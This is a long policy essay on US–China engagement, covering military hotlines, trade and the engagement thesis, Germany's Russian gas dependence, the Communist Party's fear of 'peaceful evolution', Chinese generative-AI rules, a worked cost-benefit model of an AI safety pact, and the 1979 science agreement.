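China may sometimes fail to respond simply because its officers need approval. The American Foreign Policy Council emphasizes that the military answers to the Communist Party, so an officer who picks up the phone without approval takes a personal risk. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* warns that American leaders may misread a delayed reply. The need for approval could well explain the first hours after the Hainan collision, but not the published list of eight cancellations and suspensions or the defence ministry's stated reasons for declining a call.

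China is selective about military hotlines. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* finds that China has repeatedly failed to use its line with the Philippines, which it often confronts at sea, but has agreed to set one up with Vietnam's navy. Vietnam also disputes China's claims in the South China Sea, so China's willingness to use hotlines seems to depend on the state of the relationship as well as the danger of an accident.

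When one government treats a channel as a political favour, it can suspend the channel during a dispute, however well engineers or officers have designed it. A better-designed channel may even be more vulnerable, because the more one side values it, the more the other gains by threatening to close it. Winkler proposes replacing the ministries' agreement with one between the two governments, which would make a suspension more conspicuous. Chinese leaders could still order one, but they would have more reason to hold back if they thought they needed the channel themselves. An AI incident channel would likewise be safer from the next dispute over Taiwan if Beijing were as worried about AI accidents as Washington is.

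## Trade with China and Russia as a route to liberalization

Western governments also tried to change authoritarian states through trade, on a far larger scale than any scientific exchange or naval agreement. The engagement thesis is the expectation that trade and contact would moderate or liberalize an authoritarian state. In its best-known version, trade brings growth, growth creates a middle class, and the middle class demands rights that the government eventually has to grant.

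The chain resembles Haas's spillover, since each step creates pressure for the next and much of that pressure comes from private groups. But spillover leads to more joint tasks, whereas engagement was supposed to change one partner from within. Supporters of engagement also hoped trade would create the independent interest groups that Haas had treated as a precondition for spillover.

Trade is much broader than a technical pact because it changes where millions of people work, what they can buy and whom they meet. If contact with democracies liberalizes a country, the effect should be easiest to see in trade.

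The academic evidence that growth from trade leads to democracy was mixed. In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset showed that richer countries were more likely to be democracies, and South Korea and Taiwan later democratized after decades of export-led growth. But in 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that wealth mainly helps existing democracies survive and does little to turn dictatorships into democracies. Other scholars have disputed their statistics.

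Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton political scientist who worked for Vice President Dick Cheney, separates three American expectations about China in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Miscalculating on China, With Aaron L. Friedberg*. Americans expected China's leaders to come to support the existing international system, its economy to rely more on markets, and its politics to become more liberal. Only the last is value convergence, and people who disagree about whether engagement failed are often judging it by different expectations.

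### Clinton's case for admitting China

In November 1999, Washington and Beijing agreed on terms for China to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules and settles disputes over them. President Bill Clinton then asked Congress for permanent normal trade relations, which would end the yearly decision on whether to keep American tariffs on Chinese goods low. Clinton (2000) made the case for this on 8 March in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*.

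Much of his argument was commercial. China would cut many of its tariffs by half or more within five years, while the United States only had to maintain the access China already had. Congress could not keep China out of the WTO, so a refusal would leave the new markets to European and Asian firms.

Clinton also gave reasons to expect political change. People who gained economic freedom would "demand a greater say". As state-owned firms shrank, the Party would lose its hold over workers who had depended on it for wages, housing, schools and clinics. The WTO would review some of China's decisions for the first time. Cheaper technology would spread information, and Chinese internet addresses had already grown from two million to nine million in a year. He joked that controlling the internet would be like trying to nail Jell-O to a wall.

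Clinton illustrated the process with Shenyang, an industrial city where state factories had closed and workers had protested. The local government responded by letting residents vote in limited local elections. A Party official explained that giving the masses a say would "improve social control". Clinton predicted that the official would be unable to contain what he had started, but the official's explanation suggested that the Party would concede only what helped it stay in power.

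Clinton qualified his claims. He described China as a one-party state that denied its citizens basic rights, and said WTO membership would not make it free overnight or guarantee political reform. According to USINFO (2000), he had told employees of an internet company a week earlier that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years. Yet he said in the March speech that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand".

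### China after 2001

China joined the WTO in December 2001, and the first steps expected to lead from trade to political liberalization did occur. Its economy grew about fifteenfold in dollar terms between 2000 and 2024, and by most definitions hundreds of millions of people entered the middle class. More than a billion Chinese now use the internet.

Political rights did not follow. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), an annual index from a Washington research organization, gives China 9 points out of 100, down from 15 in the 2017 edition. China received 11 out of 60 for civil liberties and −2 out of 40 for political rights. The political rights score can fall below zero because the index deducts points from governments that deliberately change the ethnic makeup of a territory.

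For 2000, around the time of Clinton's speech, Freedom House rated China 7 for political rights and 6 for civil liberties on an older scale where 7 is the worst. China's 2026 points would still earn the same two ratings, so the older scale shows no progress in a quarter of a century. The finer points scale shows a decline over the past decade.

Clinton cited Chinese democrats who supported the trade bill, including Martin Lee, the leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party. Lee had written to Clinton that hopes for political and legal reform would recede if Congress rejected the bill. In 2021 a Hong Kong court gave Lee a suspended prison sentence for taking part in an unauthorized march.

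Democracy has also retreated elsewhere. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* estimates that democracy for the average person worldwide is back to its 1978 level, and it no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy. Two countries can therefore become more alike because the democracy has become less liberal, whereas supporters of engagement expected the authoritarian state to liberalize.

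### The case that engagement failed

Washington had largely given up on the thesis by 2018. That January, the US Trade Representative said the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO", a statement that Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) called remarkable. In February, Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, both former Obama administration officials, published "The China Reckoning" in *Foreign Affairs*. ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward China Due for a ‘Reckoning’?* summarizes their argument that administrations of both parties had been too confident in America's ability to change China. Economic liberalization had not led to political openness, and China had not accepted a regional order led by the United States.

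On the political outcome, the evidence is on their side. Their critics mostly dispute what engagement was for and what else it achieved.

Friedberg agrees that engagement failed but calls it a gamble rather than a blunder. Optimism was understandable after the Soviet collapse, although the Chinese Communist Party had already purged its more reform-minded members after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. He mainly faults later administrations for not checking whether the policy was working. American companies profiting in China opposed any disruption, the September 2001 attacks drew attention elsewhere, and officials who voiced doubts risked their careers.

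Friedberg also rejects the argument that engagement was succeeding until Xi Jinping became leader in 2012. He traces tighter control at home and more assertive behavior abroad to the later years of Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. Freedom House's ratings partly support him. China already had the worst mark for political rights in 2000 and never improved on it, so Xi had no national political opening to reverse. But China's score fell by six points between the 2017 and 2021 editions, as the government interned Uyghurs in Xinjiang and suppressed protest in Hong Kong. Xi probably made China more repressive than it would otherwise have been.

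Paul Heer, the US government's National Intelligence Officer for East Asia from 2007 to 2015, answered Friedberg in *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, published in The National Interest. Heer recalls that officials understood the Party's character well, and he thinks American pressure helped make China more hostile. He concludes that engagement "just hasn't succeeded yet". This claim is hard to take seriously as a prediction because it sets no deadline, so no amount of repression could count against it.

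### Whether liberalization was a serious aim

Alastair Iain Johnston (2019) argues in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* that critics of engagement caricature what US officials expected. Officials thought trade would liberalize Chinese society by giving people more varied interests and higher expectations of their government. They were much less sure about political liberalization, which they thought would require outside pressure and depend on the Party's choices. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told the Senate in 1997 that progress on rights would be gradual and was "by no means inevitable". Robert Kapp, whose business council lobbied for the trade bill, testified that it would not bring multiparty elections to Beijing.

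In *Matters of Record* (2019), Neil Thomas reviewed Clinton's four major speeches on China, his seven national security strategies and his memoir. He suggests that Clinton emphasized political change in March 2000 to win a sceptical Congress's support for the China trade bill. In 1998 Clinton had said he did not believe that trade alone would inevitably bring openness and freedom. His strategies sought progress on human rights in China but never mentioned democratizing it. Even the last one, published after Congress had approved the bill, promised no political transformation.

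This evidence shows that the administration did not base its whole policy on China becoming a democracy, but officials may still have hoped for this. Thomas himself finds "a genuine expectation of some liberalization", and we cannot tell from public documents what Clinton privately believed. Johnston quotes Clinton in 1997 comparing China's future with the fall of the Berlin Wall and adding, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston reads this as a prediction that the regime would come under pressure, not that China would become democratic, but few listeners would have noticed the difference.

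The Clinton administration's actions support Johnston better than its statements do. In 1993 Clinton made China's trade status conditional on progress in human rights, but he dropped the condition a year later without getting that progress. Afterwards the administration mostly sought small concessions, such as the release of particular dissidents. So officials who believed that liberalization needed outside pressure had given up their strongest means of applying it.

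J. Stapleton Roy, the ambassador in Beijing at the time, defends the retreat in a *Foreign Affairs* exchange that opens with Wang Jisi's *The View From China* (2018). He thinks the 1993 condition was misguided because it set one American interest against another. He adds that critics of engagement confuse the values governments cite in public with the interests that guide their decisions. He may well be right, but this is an awkward defence of engagement, because hopes of political change were part of the public case for it.

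Johnston also objects to judging China by a single standard. He argues that the world has several international orders with different rules, and that China strongly supports some of them, such as the United Nations and the rules on sovereignty. It strongly opposes rules on how governments should treat their own citizens. Its record on trade is mixed. Its tariffs fell sharply after it joined the WTO, but according to OECD figures for 2014 to 2018, its barriers to trade in services fell in eight sectors, rose in ten and stayed the same in four.

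In 1997 Clinton listed six areas in which engagement should draw China into international arrangements: security, trade, arms control, crime and terrorism, the environment, and human rights. Johnston finds that China became more supportive in all of them except human rights. Thomas summarizes a similar finding by the economist David Dollar, who reviewed eight issues. Dollar found that China moved towards American preferences on climate change, nuclear proliferation, and trade and currency imbalances. The main disappointments were market access for American firms, the South China Sea, and democracy and human rights.

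These findings refute the claim that China became less cooperative in every area. They do not show that engagement caused the cooperation, since China had its own reasons to limit pollution and the spread of nuclear weapons.

The evidence that Chinese society became more liberal has a similar problem. Johnston cites surveys in which educated young people in cities, people who have had contact with other countries, and employees of joint ventures tend to hold more liberal views. Some of them may have been more liberal before they travelled or took those jobs. Even if trade changed their views, they had no competitive national election in which to act on them.

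### The realist case for trade

Some of the harshest critics of engagement are structural realists, who think states compete above all for relative power. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, argues that liberal illusions led the United States to build up a rival. The political scientist Dong Jung Kim replies in *A Twenty Years' Crisis?* (2023) that a realist could have recommended the same policy. If only the United States had refused to trade with China, German and Japanese firms would have taken the orders, China would have kept growing, and the United States would have lost ground to all three countries. Refusing to trade makes sense only if a government can persuade other major economies to join it.

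In the 1990s, Washington had little prospect of persuading other countries to join it in restricting trade with China. In November 1993, while Clinton's human rights condition on trade was in force, the German chancellor Helmut Kohl signed contracts worth three billion dollars in China. An American official said that none of China's main trading partners intended to copy American tariff increases. Clinton relied heavily on the fear of losing business to competitors when he asked for permanent trade relations with China in 2000, and George W. Bush's administration did the same.

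Kim also shows that critics cannot blame liberalism as a whole. Liberals who put human rights first opposed rewarding a repressive government with trade, but they lost the argument to liberals who expected trade to bring peace. Kim claims only that some of the presidents' arguments fit realism, not that the presidents were realists. A president seeking votes in Congress will use any argument that works, so these arguments are weak evidence of motives.

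The economic reasoning has held up only in part. Chinese goods already faced low American tariffs before 2000, but the new law removed the threat of higher ones. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found in 2016 that this change increased imports from China and led to the loss of many American manufacturing jobs. Supporters of the law had also focused more on what the United States might lose to Europe and Japan than on how much China would gain on the United States, though China's gains turned out to matter more.

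### A China without engagement

Judging the policy requires comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. Johnston imagines a hostile, isolated and nuclear-armed China under the same Party, with fewer reasons to leave Taiwan alone or to support limits on nuclear weapons. Neil Thomas suggests something like a much larger Iran. Barshefsky, then Clinton's trade representative, gave a similar warning in *Trade and American National Security* (2000). She thought China would see no economic reason for an American refusal and would read hostility into whatever the United States did next. In CSIS's *Evaluating U.S. Engagement with China*, Friedberg grants that China might have become more aggressive without engagement but says it would also have been weaker.

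Friedberg argues that governments had an alternative to both the policy Washington followed and complete isolation: they could have kept trading with China while regularly reviewing the results and adjusting their policies. This is a sensible criticism of how they managed the policy, but it does not identify which adjustment would have made China freer.

Cuba and Vietnam offer a rough comparison for judging how trade affected China's politics. The United States has kept an embargo on Cuba since the early 1960s but normalized trade with Vietnam, which joined the WTO in 2007. Both countries are still under Communist rule. They differ from China in too many ways to prove anything, but they suggest that trade policy has less influence on political freedom than either side of the American debate assumes. Trade policy's effects on poverty and national power are much easier to find.

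### From Bahr to Russian gas

West Germany had tried a related policy on the Soviet bloc decades earlier. In July 1963 Egon Bahr, an aide to West Berlin's mayor, Willy Brandt, proposed "change through rapprochement" in a speech at Tutzing in Bavaria. The Berlin Wall was almost two years old, and the West had no way to remove the East German government that had built it. Bahr argued that pressure made communist leaders more rigid, and that they might loosen their control in small steps if they felt safer.

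Brandt became chancellor in 1969 and applied these ideas in Ostpolitik, his policy towards the communist east. His government accepted the postwar borders in practice, signed treaties with Moscow, Warsaw and East Berlin, and obtained easier travel for families divided by the border. In February 1970, West German companies and banks agreed to supply the Soviet Union with steel pipe and credit in return for natural gas, which began to arrive in 1973. The Reagan administration tried to block a larger pipeline in 1982 with sanctions on European suppliers, but gave up after a few months.

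Soviet gas kept arriving through the remaining crises of the Cold War, and Germany reunited peacefully in 1990. Many German politicians took this as proof that the policy had worked, although Soviet economic decline probably did more to end the Cold War. By the 2000s the slogan had become "change through trade", and its supporters expected much more from commerce itself than Bahr, who had relied on negotiated concessions such as travel permits.

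Russian politics moved away from liberalization. Freedom House downgraded Russia from "Partly Free" to "Not Free" for 2004. In September 2005 Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, agreed with two German companies to build Nord Stream, a pipeline under the Baltic Sea that bypassed Ukraine and Poland. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder supported the project and took a senior position with the pipeline company soon after leaving office. Gas began to flow in 2011.

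After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the European Union imposed sanctions that excluded gas. In September 2015 Gazprom and five European companies agreed to build Nord Stream 2, which would double the capacity of the route. The German government insisted for years that this was a commercial project. Poland and Ukraine objected that it would let Russia cut off gas to Ukraine while still supplying Germany. Also in 2015, the German company BASF gave Gazprom control of Germany's largest gas storage site, which was nearly empty as the winter of 2021 approached.

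By then Russia supplied over 40 percent of the European Union's imported gas and more than half of Germany's. Chancellor Olaf Scholz halted approval of Nord Stream 2 on 22 February 2022, after Moscow recognized two breakaway regions of Ukraine. Russia launched its full-scale invasion two days later.

### Unequal dependence

Europe and Russia both depended on the gas trade. Its supporters had argued that they needed it equally, so neither would risk a break, but a break would hurt Europe sooner. Homes and chemical plants need gas every day, and Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship when the war began. Russia could manage for much longer without gas revenue because it earned far more from oil. Prices also rose when Russia reduced gas deliveries, which made up for some of the lost sales. Vladimir Putin also had less to fear from his voters than Scholz did.

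The gas trade failed to deter Russia's invasion of Ukraine and restricted Europe's response to it. European governments imposed sanctions on Russian banks within days but kept buying Russian gas. Russia itself made most of the cuts in supply, stopping deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria in April 2022 and through Nord Stream at the end of August. Explosions that September wrecked three of the four lines in the two Nord Stream pipelines.

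Russia also suffered in the longer run, but too late to affect its decision to invade. European countries found other suppliers, built import terminals and used less gas. Russian pipeline gas fell from over 40 percent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 to about 8 percent in 2023. Gazprom could not easily redirect this gas to China, because the pipelines from its main western Siberian fields led to Europe. For 2023, it reported its first annual loss in more than 20 years.

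The United States has discovered a similar weakness in its trade with China. Friedberg warned in the 2022 interview that American manufacturers depended almost completely on China for rare earth minerals. In 2025, China restricted exports of several of these minerals in response to American tariffs.

German leaders have since disagreed about what they had expected from Russia. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the foreign minister when companies agreed to build Nord Stream 2, admitted in April 2022 that his support for it had clearly been a mistake. Angela Merkel, chancellor from 2005 to 2021, said that she had never believed in change through trade, only in keeping a connection with a nuclear power. Her account resembles Johnston's defence of American policy. But if Merkel did not expect trade to make Russia less dangerous, it is harder to see why, apart from the low price, she let Germany depend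 on Russia for so much gas.

### Trade and safety agreements compared

Trade was a far more favorable test of the engagement thesis than any AI safety agreement could be. Hundreds of millions of Chinese became richer and went online, but the Party, which treated liberal influence from abroad as a threat, kept its monopoly on power. Anyone who expects regular talks about AI accidents to liberalize China needs a different mechanism. The failure of trade does not rule out the influence that Evangelista described scientists having on leaders in the Soviet Union, because that influence did not depend on a middle class. However, the scientists influenced weapons policy.

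A safety agreement could still achieve its purpose without political liberalization. China joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 1992 and later accepted the ban on chemical weapons without becoming more democratic. Roy attributes the first decision to a change in how Beijing saw its interests. Under Mao, China had welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons as a way to weaken the great powers, but under Deng Xiaoping it came to see proliferation as a danger to itself. Beijing could come to see AI accidents the same way.

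The complaint that engagement strengthened a rival also applies less to a warning line, which would bring China no export earnings or factories. It would apply more to an agreement to share technical research, since some methods that make models safer also make them more useful.

Germany's reliance on Russian gas suggests that each side would need to keep its own means of detecting accidents, even if the other's warnings were reliable for years. If a rival stopped sending warnings, a government that had relied on them and neglected its own monitoring would be as exposed as Germany was.

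## China's fear of "peaceful evolution"

The Chinese Communist Party, like supporters of engagement, thought that contact with the West could liberalize China, and it set out to prevent this. It calls the danger "peaceful evolution", meaning a suspected Western strategy of ending its rule through contact and ideas instead of force. A government that expects spillover can still sign a limited agreement and block the ways cooperation would spread.

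### Dulles's speeches and Mao's reading of them

The phrase "peaceful evolution" goes back to John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Peaceful Evolution*, he told senators in 1953 that liberation from Soviet rule could come through a "process short of war". The Scholar's Stage's *Maoist Echoes* traces the Chinese Communist Party's worry back to 1949, when Secretary of State Dean Acheson wrote that he hoped China's "democratic individualism" would reassert itself.

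In a December 1958 speech excerpted in Time, Dulles explained how he expected the change to happen. He argued that communist states could not industrialize without educating people, and that educated people would see through Marxism. People would also demand more of what they produced. He thought these pressures would change communist governments sooner if the West denied them victories abroad.

In the U.S. State Department's *Address by the Secretary of State, San Francisco, June 28, 1957* (1957), Dulles called communist rule in China "a passing and not a perpetual phase" and said Americans should do all they could to help it pass. He rejected trade and cultural exchange because he thought trade would build up China's military and exchanges would expose its neighbours to subversion. But he added that the United States would have such relations if it believed they would hasten the end of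 communist rule. A suspicious reader in Beijing could conclude that any later American offer of trade or exchange was a new way to pursue the same aim.

*Memoirs, Chinese Finance Minister Bo Yibo, Excerpt on Preventing 'Peaceful Evolution'* (Bo, 1991) describes how, in November 1959, Mao Zedong had his secretary find three of Dulles's recent speeches, add commentaries based on Mao's views and hand them out at a small meeting of leaders in Hangzhou. Mao told the meeting that by peaceful change Dulles meant that the United States would keep its own order and change China's.

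Bo published this account two years after the Tiananmen protests, when the Party was again campaigning against peaceful evolution, so he had reason to stress Mao's foresight. His translator could not trace one of the statements Bo attributes to Dulles, though its wording resembles the 1957 address.

Mao also had domestic uses for the idea. That summer his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, had criticized the Great Leap Forward, the crash industrialization drive that led to a famine that killed tens of millions. Mao took the criticism as part of a joint attack by enemies at home and abroad, a judgment even Bo calls an error. He was also quarrelling with Nikita Khrushchev, and saw Khrushchev's talks with Eisenhower as another form of what Dulles wanted. In 1960 he called Peng and seven others on the Central Committee revisionists. From the start, peaceful evolution was both a fairly accurate reading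 of Dulles's hopes and a way to discredit colleagues.

### Lessons from Tiananmen and the Soviet collapse

In June 1989 the army killed protesters in Beijing, and that autumn communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. In *We Must Adhere To Socialism and Prevent Peaceful Evolution Towards Capitalism*, Deng (1989) told a former president of Tanzania that the West was waging "a third world war without gunsmoke". He also said that Eastern Europe's trouble had "started from inside" and that China's leaders were partly to blame for the trouble in China. Deng thought Western influence was most dangerous when the Party failed to resist it at home. Jiang Zemin, who became general secretary in 1989, told Party theorists in 1991 that corruption gave hostile forces an opening, in a speech quoted in Matthew Johnson's essay in *The Life of the Party* (Chiu, Kardon and Kelly, 2025).

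After 1991 the Chinese Communist Party studied the Soviet collapse at length. The Diplomat's *The CCP's Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union's Collapse* (2022) summarizes the political scientist David Shambaugh's count of the lessons it drew. Political failures ranked first, followed by 15 social lessons and 14 economic ones. Only six lessons were international, and the Party blamed the West in two of those. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Analyses of Soviet Failure* examines an official television series that blamed the Soviet party itself and found nothing deeply wrong with the Soviet system.

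Chinese explanations of the Soviet collapse have since put more emphasis on lost belief. ChinaTalk's *Learning from the Soviet Collapse* translates remarks in which Xi Jinping points out that the Soviet party took power with 200,000 members and lost it with nearly 20 million. The Harvard political scientist Elizabeth Perry, writing in CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse*, finds growing attention to "historical nihilism", the Party's term for doubts about its official history and heroes. Chinese leaders blame the collapse on both economic stagnation and lost faith, so they have reason to trade and borrow technology while policing the ideas that arrive with them.

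In April 2013, a few months after Xi took over, the Party's General Office sent officials a confidential notice known as Document No. 9. ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023) says the notice warned that seven "false ideological trends", including constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society and Western ideas of journalism, could lead to "major disorder". ChinaFile's editors published a translation of the leaked text in *Document 9* (2013). They were confident that it was authentic but unsure whether it expressed the view of the whole leadership or of one faction. That question matters less now because later policy has followed the document so closely.

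The language has also become public. In May 2025 the government issued its first white paper on national security, in which it accused anti-China forces of trying to "Westernize and fragment the nation", according to *Key role of national security stressed* (Cui, 2025).

### How the Party blocks spillover

Political spillover depends on independent groups, which foreign organizations can help with money, training and contacts. Since January 2017 China has controlled these foreign organizations through its foreign NGO law, which put the police in charge of registration. A foreign group that wants an office must find an approved Chinese sponsor, submit its plans every year and stay out of politics, and it may not raise money or recruit members in mainland China. ChinaFile's *Representative Office FAQs* explain that a group can instead file paperwork for a temporary activity, which it must carry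 out with a Chinese partner.

The number of registered offices has nevertheless grown. Li (2020), in China Daily, gives 305 at the end of 2017, 441 at the end of 2018 and 524 at the end of 2019. ChinaFile counted 611 in July 2022. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) reports 728 in March 2026, after 62 new registrations in 2025, the most in five years. A common estimate before the law was that about 7,000 foreign groups were active in China, but most had no legal status and many ran only occasional projects, so that figure is not directly comparable with the number of registered offices.

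Which groups register is more informative than how many. Conventus Law mentions two accountancy bodies and the American Heart Association among the well-known registrations of 2024. Parts of Shanghai now offer foreign groups a fast track. The Party wants foreign expertise in fields such as accounting and cardiology, and the law lets it admit groups that provide it while keeping out organizations that might train campaigners. Ordinary exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or scientific institutes fall under other rules, so a foreign university's AI laboratory can hold a workshop with a Chinese one more easily than a foreign advocacy group can open an office in China.

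Lindberg's officials and Peter Haas's expert networks could influence governments only because their members talked fairly freely. In 2023 China extended its counter-espionage law from state secrets to other documents and data that bear on national security and interests, without clearly defining these. An engineer who wants to describe an AI accident to a foreign colleague may not know beforehand whether doing so is legal. In the spring of that year, China's largest academic database cut off foreign universities from parts of its collection.

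The United States has restricted contact too, for example by ending its Fulbright exchanges with China in 2020. Isaac Kardon, an editor of *The Life of the Party*, attributes the decline in scholarly contact to restrictions on both sides. Not every Chinese control comes from fear of peaceful evolution, since any government wants to catch spies.

The Party also supervises what scholars may conclude. Daniel Koss, in the same collection, writes that inspectors spent two months in each of two official history offices in Hebei province. They gave the Party's own office 41 tasks, including monthly study of Xi's latest statements, and told historians to examine and clean up their social media accounts. AI engineers probably face less of this, because the Party's legitimacy depends on history, but the inspectors use the same procedures elsewhere. A Chinese engineer can bring home a foreign finding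 that a training method is dangerous, but would risk a career by bringing home the view that outsiders should be free to criticize the government's use of AI. So expert networks can still spread technical beliefs in China, but they have little room to change loyalties.

These controls also deprive the Party itself of information. Koss argues that leaders who punish unwelcome accounts of history lose the chance to learn from past mistakes. The Party could likewise fail to learn from AI accidents if engineers are afraid to report them.

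### Chinese rules on AI

Chinese policy treats AI as a political matter as well as a technical one. Jude Blanchette, also writing in *The Life of the Party*, describes a security doctrine that Xi launched in 2014, which now covers 20 fields, including AI, and is founded on the Party's own political security. This is securitization on a very large scale, in which the government treats ordinary subjects as security threats to justify restrictions. Wang Yizhou of Peking University has warned that treating every problem as a security problem would overwhelm the state.

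China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The official list of these values includes democracy and freedom, and the Party reserves the right to define both terms.

A February 2024 technical standard turned the rule into tests. It lists 31 kinds of risk, and the first group consists of violations of core socialist values. A developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is tested on. The standard also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial violations. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it easier to put them all under one heading.

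Functional spillover from an AI accident pact would soon create demand for common tests, and American negotiators could hardly accept one that fails a model for criticizing the Communist Party. If they did, the pact would spread Chinese norms. The problem is avoidable because the 2023 measures exempt developers who don't offer their models to the public in mainland China. Cooperation could widen without any convergence of values if negotiators limited common tests to questions such as whether a model evades its operators' controls or helps someone make a biological weapon, and left political content to each country.

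China proposed roughly such a division in its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. The text calls for AI to be tested according to its level of risk and kept under human control. It also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order, and drawing "ideological lines" to obstruct their AI development. The demand for non-interference protects the Party from foreign political influence, and the objection to ideological lines is also a complaint about American export controls. Both make it harder for a partner to attach political conditions to technical work.

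### A worked example

Suppose Washington offers China an AI safety pact with regular exchanges of engineers, and Chinese leaders think it would lower the yearly chance of a disastrous AI accident in their country from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. If such an accident would do them 1,000 units of harm, the pact's expected benefit to them is 0.002 × 1,000, or 2 units a year.

They also value staying in power at 10,000 units. They believe that if Washington is using the exchanges to promote political change, the exchanges will raise their yearly chance of losing power by 0.05 percentage points, at a cost of 0.0005 × 10,000, or 5 units. They cannot be sure of Washington's motive, so they multiply this cost by *h*, the probability that the motive is political:

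value of the full pact = 2 − 5*h*

If *h* is 0.2, the pact is worth 1 unit and the leaders sign it. If American officials then announce that working together will make China freer, and *h* rises to 0.6, the pact is worth −1 and the leaders refuse it, although the accident risk has not changed.

They could instead sign a narrow pact limited to written warnings. This might provide half the safety benefit with a fifth of the political risk, so its value is 1 − *h*. Or they could accept the exchanges but supervise their own engineers closely. If supervision also cuts the political risk to a fifth, but makes engineers more guarded and so reduces the safety benefit by a quarter, the value is 1.5 − *h*.

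| Option | Value if *h* = 0.2 | Value if *h* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full pact | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Warnings only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Full pact, with supervised engineers | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a very small perceived threat to the regime can outweigh a real gain in safety. The stated hope for convergence also makes the narrow pact more attractive than the unsupervised one, and choosing the narrow pact removes the contact meant to produce convergence. Supervision is the best option in both columns and the closest to what China has done. The better the Party is at preventing spillover, the more it can cooperate at a tolerable risk to the regime.

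The weakest assumption is that an American announcement would change *h* very much. The 2025 white paper suggests that Beijing already assumes hostile intent, and moving *h* from 0.9 to 0.95 would change little. An announcement could still do harm inside the Chinese government, where officials who favour a pact have to defend it to colleagues. Their opponents could quote the announcement against it, much as Mao used quotations in his Hangzhou handouts. Whether Americans could honestly keep such a hope to themselves is a separate question.

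### When the fear decides the outcome

China's record gives good reason to doubt that the fear prevents agreements. China joined the WTO even though Clinton had publicly said that membership would loosen the Party's hold. Yeling Tan, another contributor to *The Life of the Party*, finds that the strongest objections in Beijing came from industries and their ministries, which feared foreign competition. Little more than two years after his warning about a war without gunsmoke, Deng (1992) praised the rapid growth of the special economic zones, where foreign investors were most active. China has also joined many technical bodies and arms control treaties.

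Joining the WTO offered China economic gains large enough to outweigh the political risk, and the Party could reduce that risk with censorship and policing. The fear of peaceful evolution matters more when an agreement deals directly with political rights. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free speech and association, in 1998 but has never ratified it. It ratified the companion covenant on economic and social rights in 2001.

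At other times the fear is probably a pretext, as it partly was when Mao used it against Peng. The fear is more likely to be sincere when a restriction concerns people and ideas that could plausibly weaken the Party, and when the Party gives something up to maintain it. The limits on foreign advocacy groups meet both conditions, since they also deprive China of expertise and money. The suspension of climate and drug talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan does not, because Beijing did not claim that those talks were subversive. Chinese distrust at the 2024 AI talks in Geneva likewise had a more concrete source, American limits on chip sales.

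By this reasoning, fear of peaceful evolution should not stop China from accepting an AI incident channel, since a few officials exchanging warnings pose almost no threat to the Party. The fear is more likely to matter when someone proposes resident inspectors, joint laboratories or a role for independent groups, the additions a neofunctionalist would hope for. Washington could make the channel easier to accept by including a promise of non-interference. It would give up little by doing so unless it wanted the pact to do more than prevent accidents.

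## The US–China Science and Technology Agreement, 1979 to today

The Chinese Communist Party fears contact, and American officials also increasingly worry that scientific cooperation gives China technology it could use against the United States. This worry has reshaped the US–China Science and Technology Agreement, the first major agreement between the two governments. Cooperation under the agreement widened for more than three decades but has contracted since 2018, and the State Department says the current version excludes work on sensitive technologies such as AI.

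### A political decision to cooperate

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the agreement on 31 January 1979, a few weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. DeMarco (2024), in *From Collaboration to Controversy*, traces the agreement's origins through American and German archives. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted a technologically stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, with which the United States had signed a science agreement in 1972. Other officials hoped to sell technology, gain access to Chinese oil and get to know China's future leaders. Richard Atkinson, who headed the National Science Foundation, remembers simply believing that international science was a good thing.

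The large programme of scientific cooperation followed the political settlement, although functionalists would expect cooperation to help bring about diplomatic relations. Small scholarly exchanges did help in the 1970s, but when Carter's officials wanted to expand them in 1978, Beijing insisted on normal relations first. It was seeking concessions on Taiwan, and it could get technology from western Europe in the meantime.

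China supplied the first draft of the agreement, which closely resembled its recent agreements with France and West Germany. DeMarco suggests this may explain why the agreement was broader than most American science agreements, which tend to cover only work between governments. Chinese negotiators resisted American language on intellectual property, pointing out that it had no basis in Chinese law.

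Brzezinski doubted that the opening would last. He told Carter that earlier surges of Western influence in China had ended in unrest and xenophobia, and that the United States had only a "window".

### From physics to electric cars

The first sub-agreement, signed that January, covered high-energy physics. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) estimates that about 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements eventually accompanied the main text, on subjects from agriculture to nuclear fusion. *Renewed US-China science pact advances cooperation, despite tech wars*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, counts nearly 100 protocols. By 1987, Reagan's science office had concluded that the work was directly benefiting American science, and admitted that agencies had at first underestimated the benefit.

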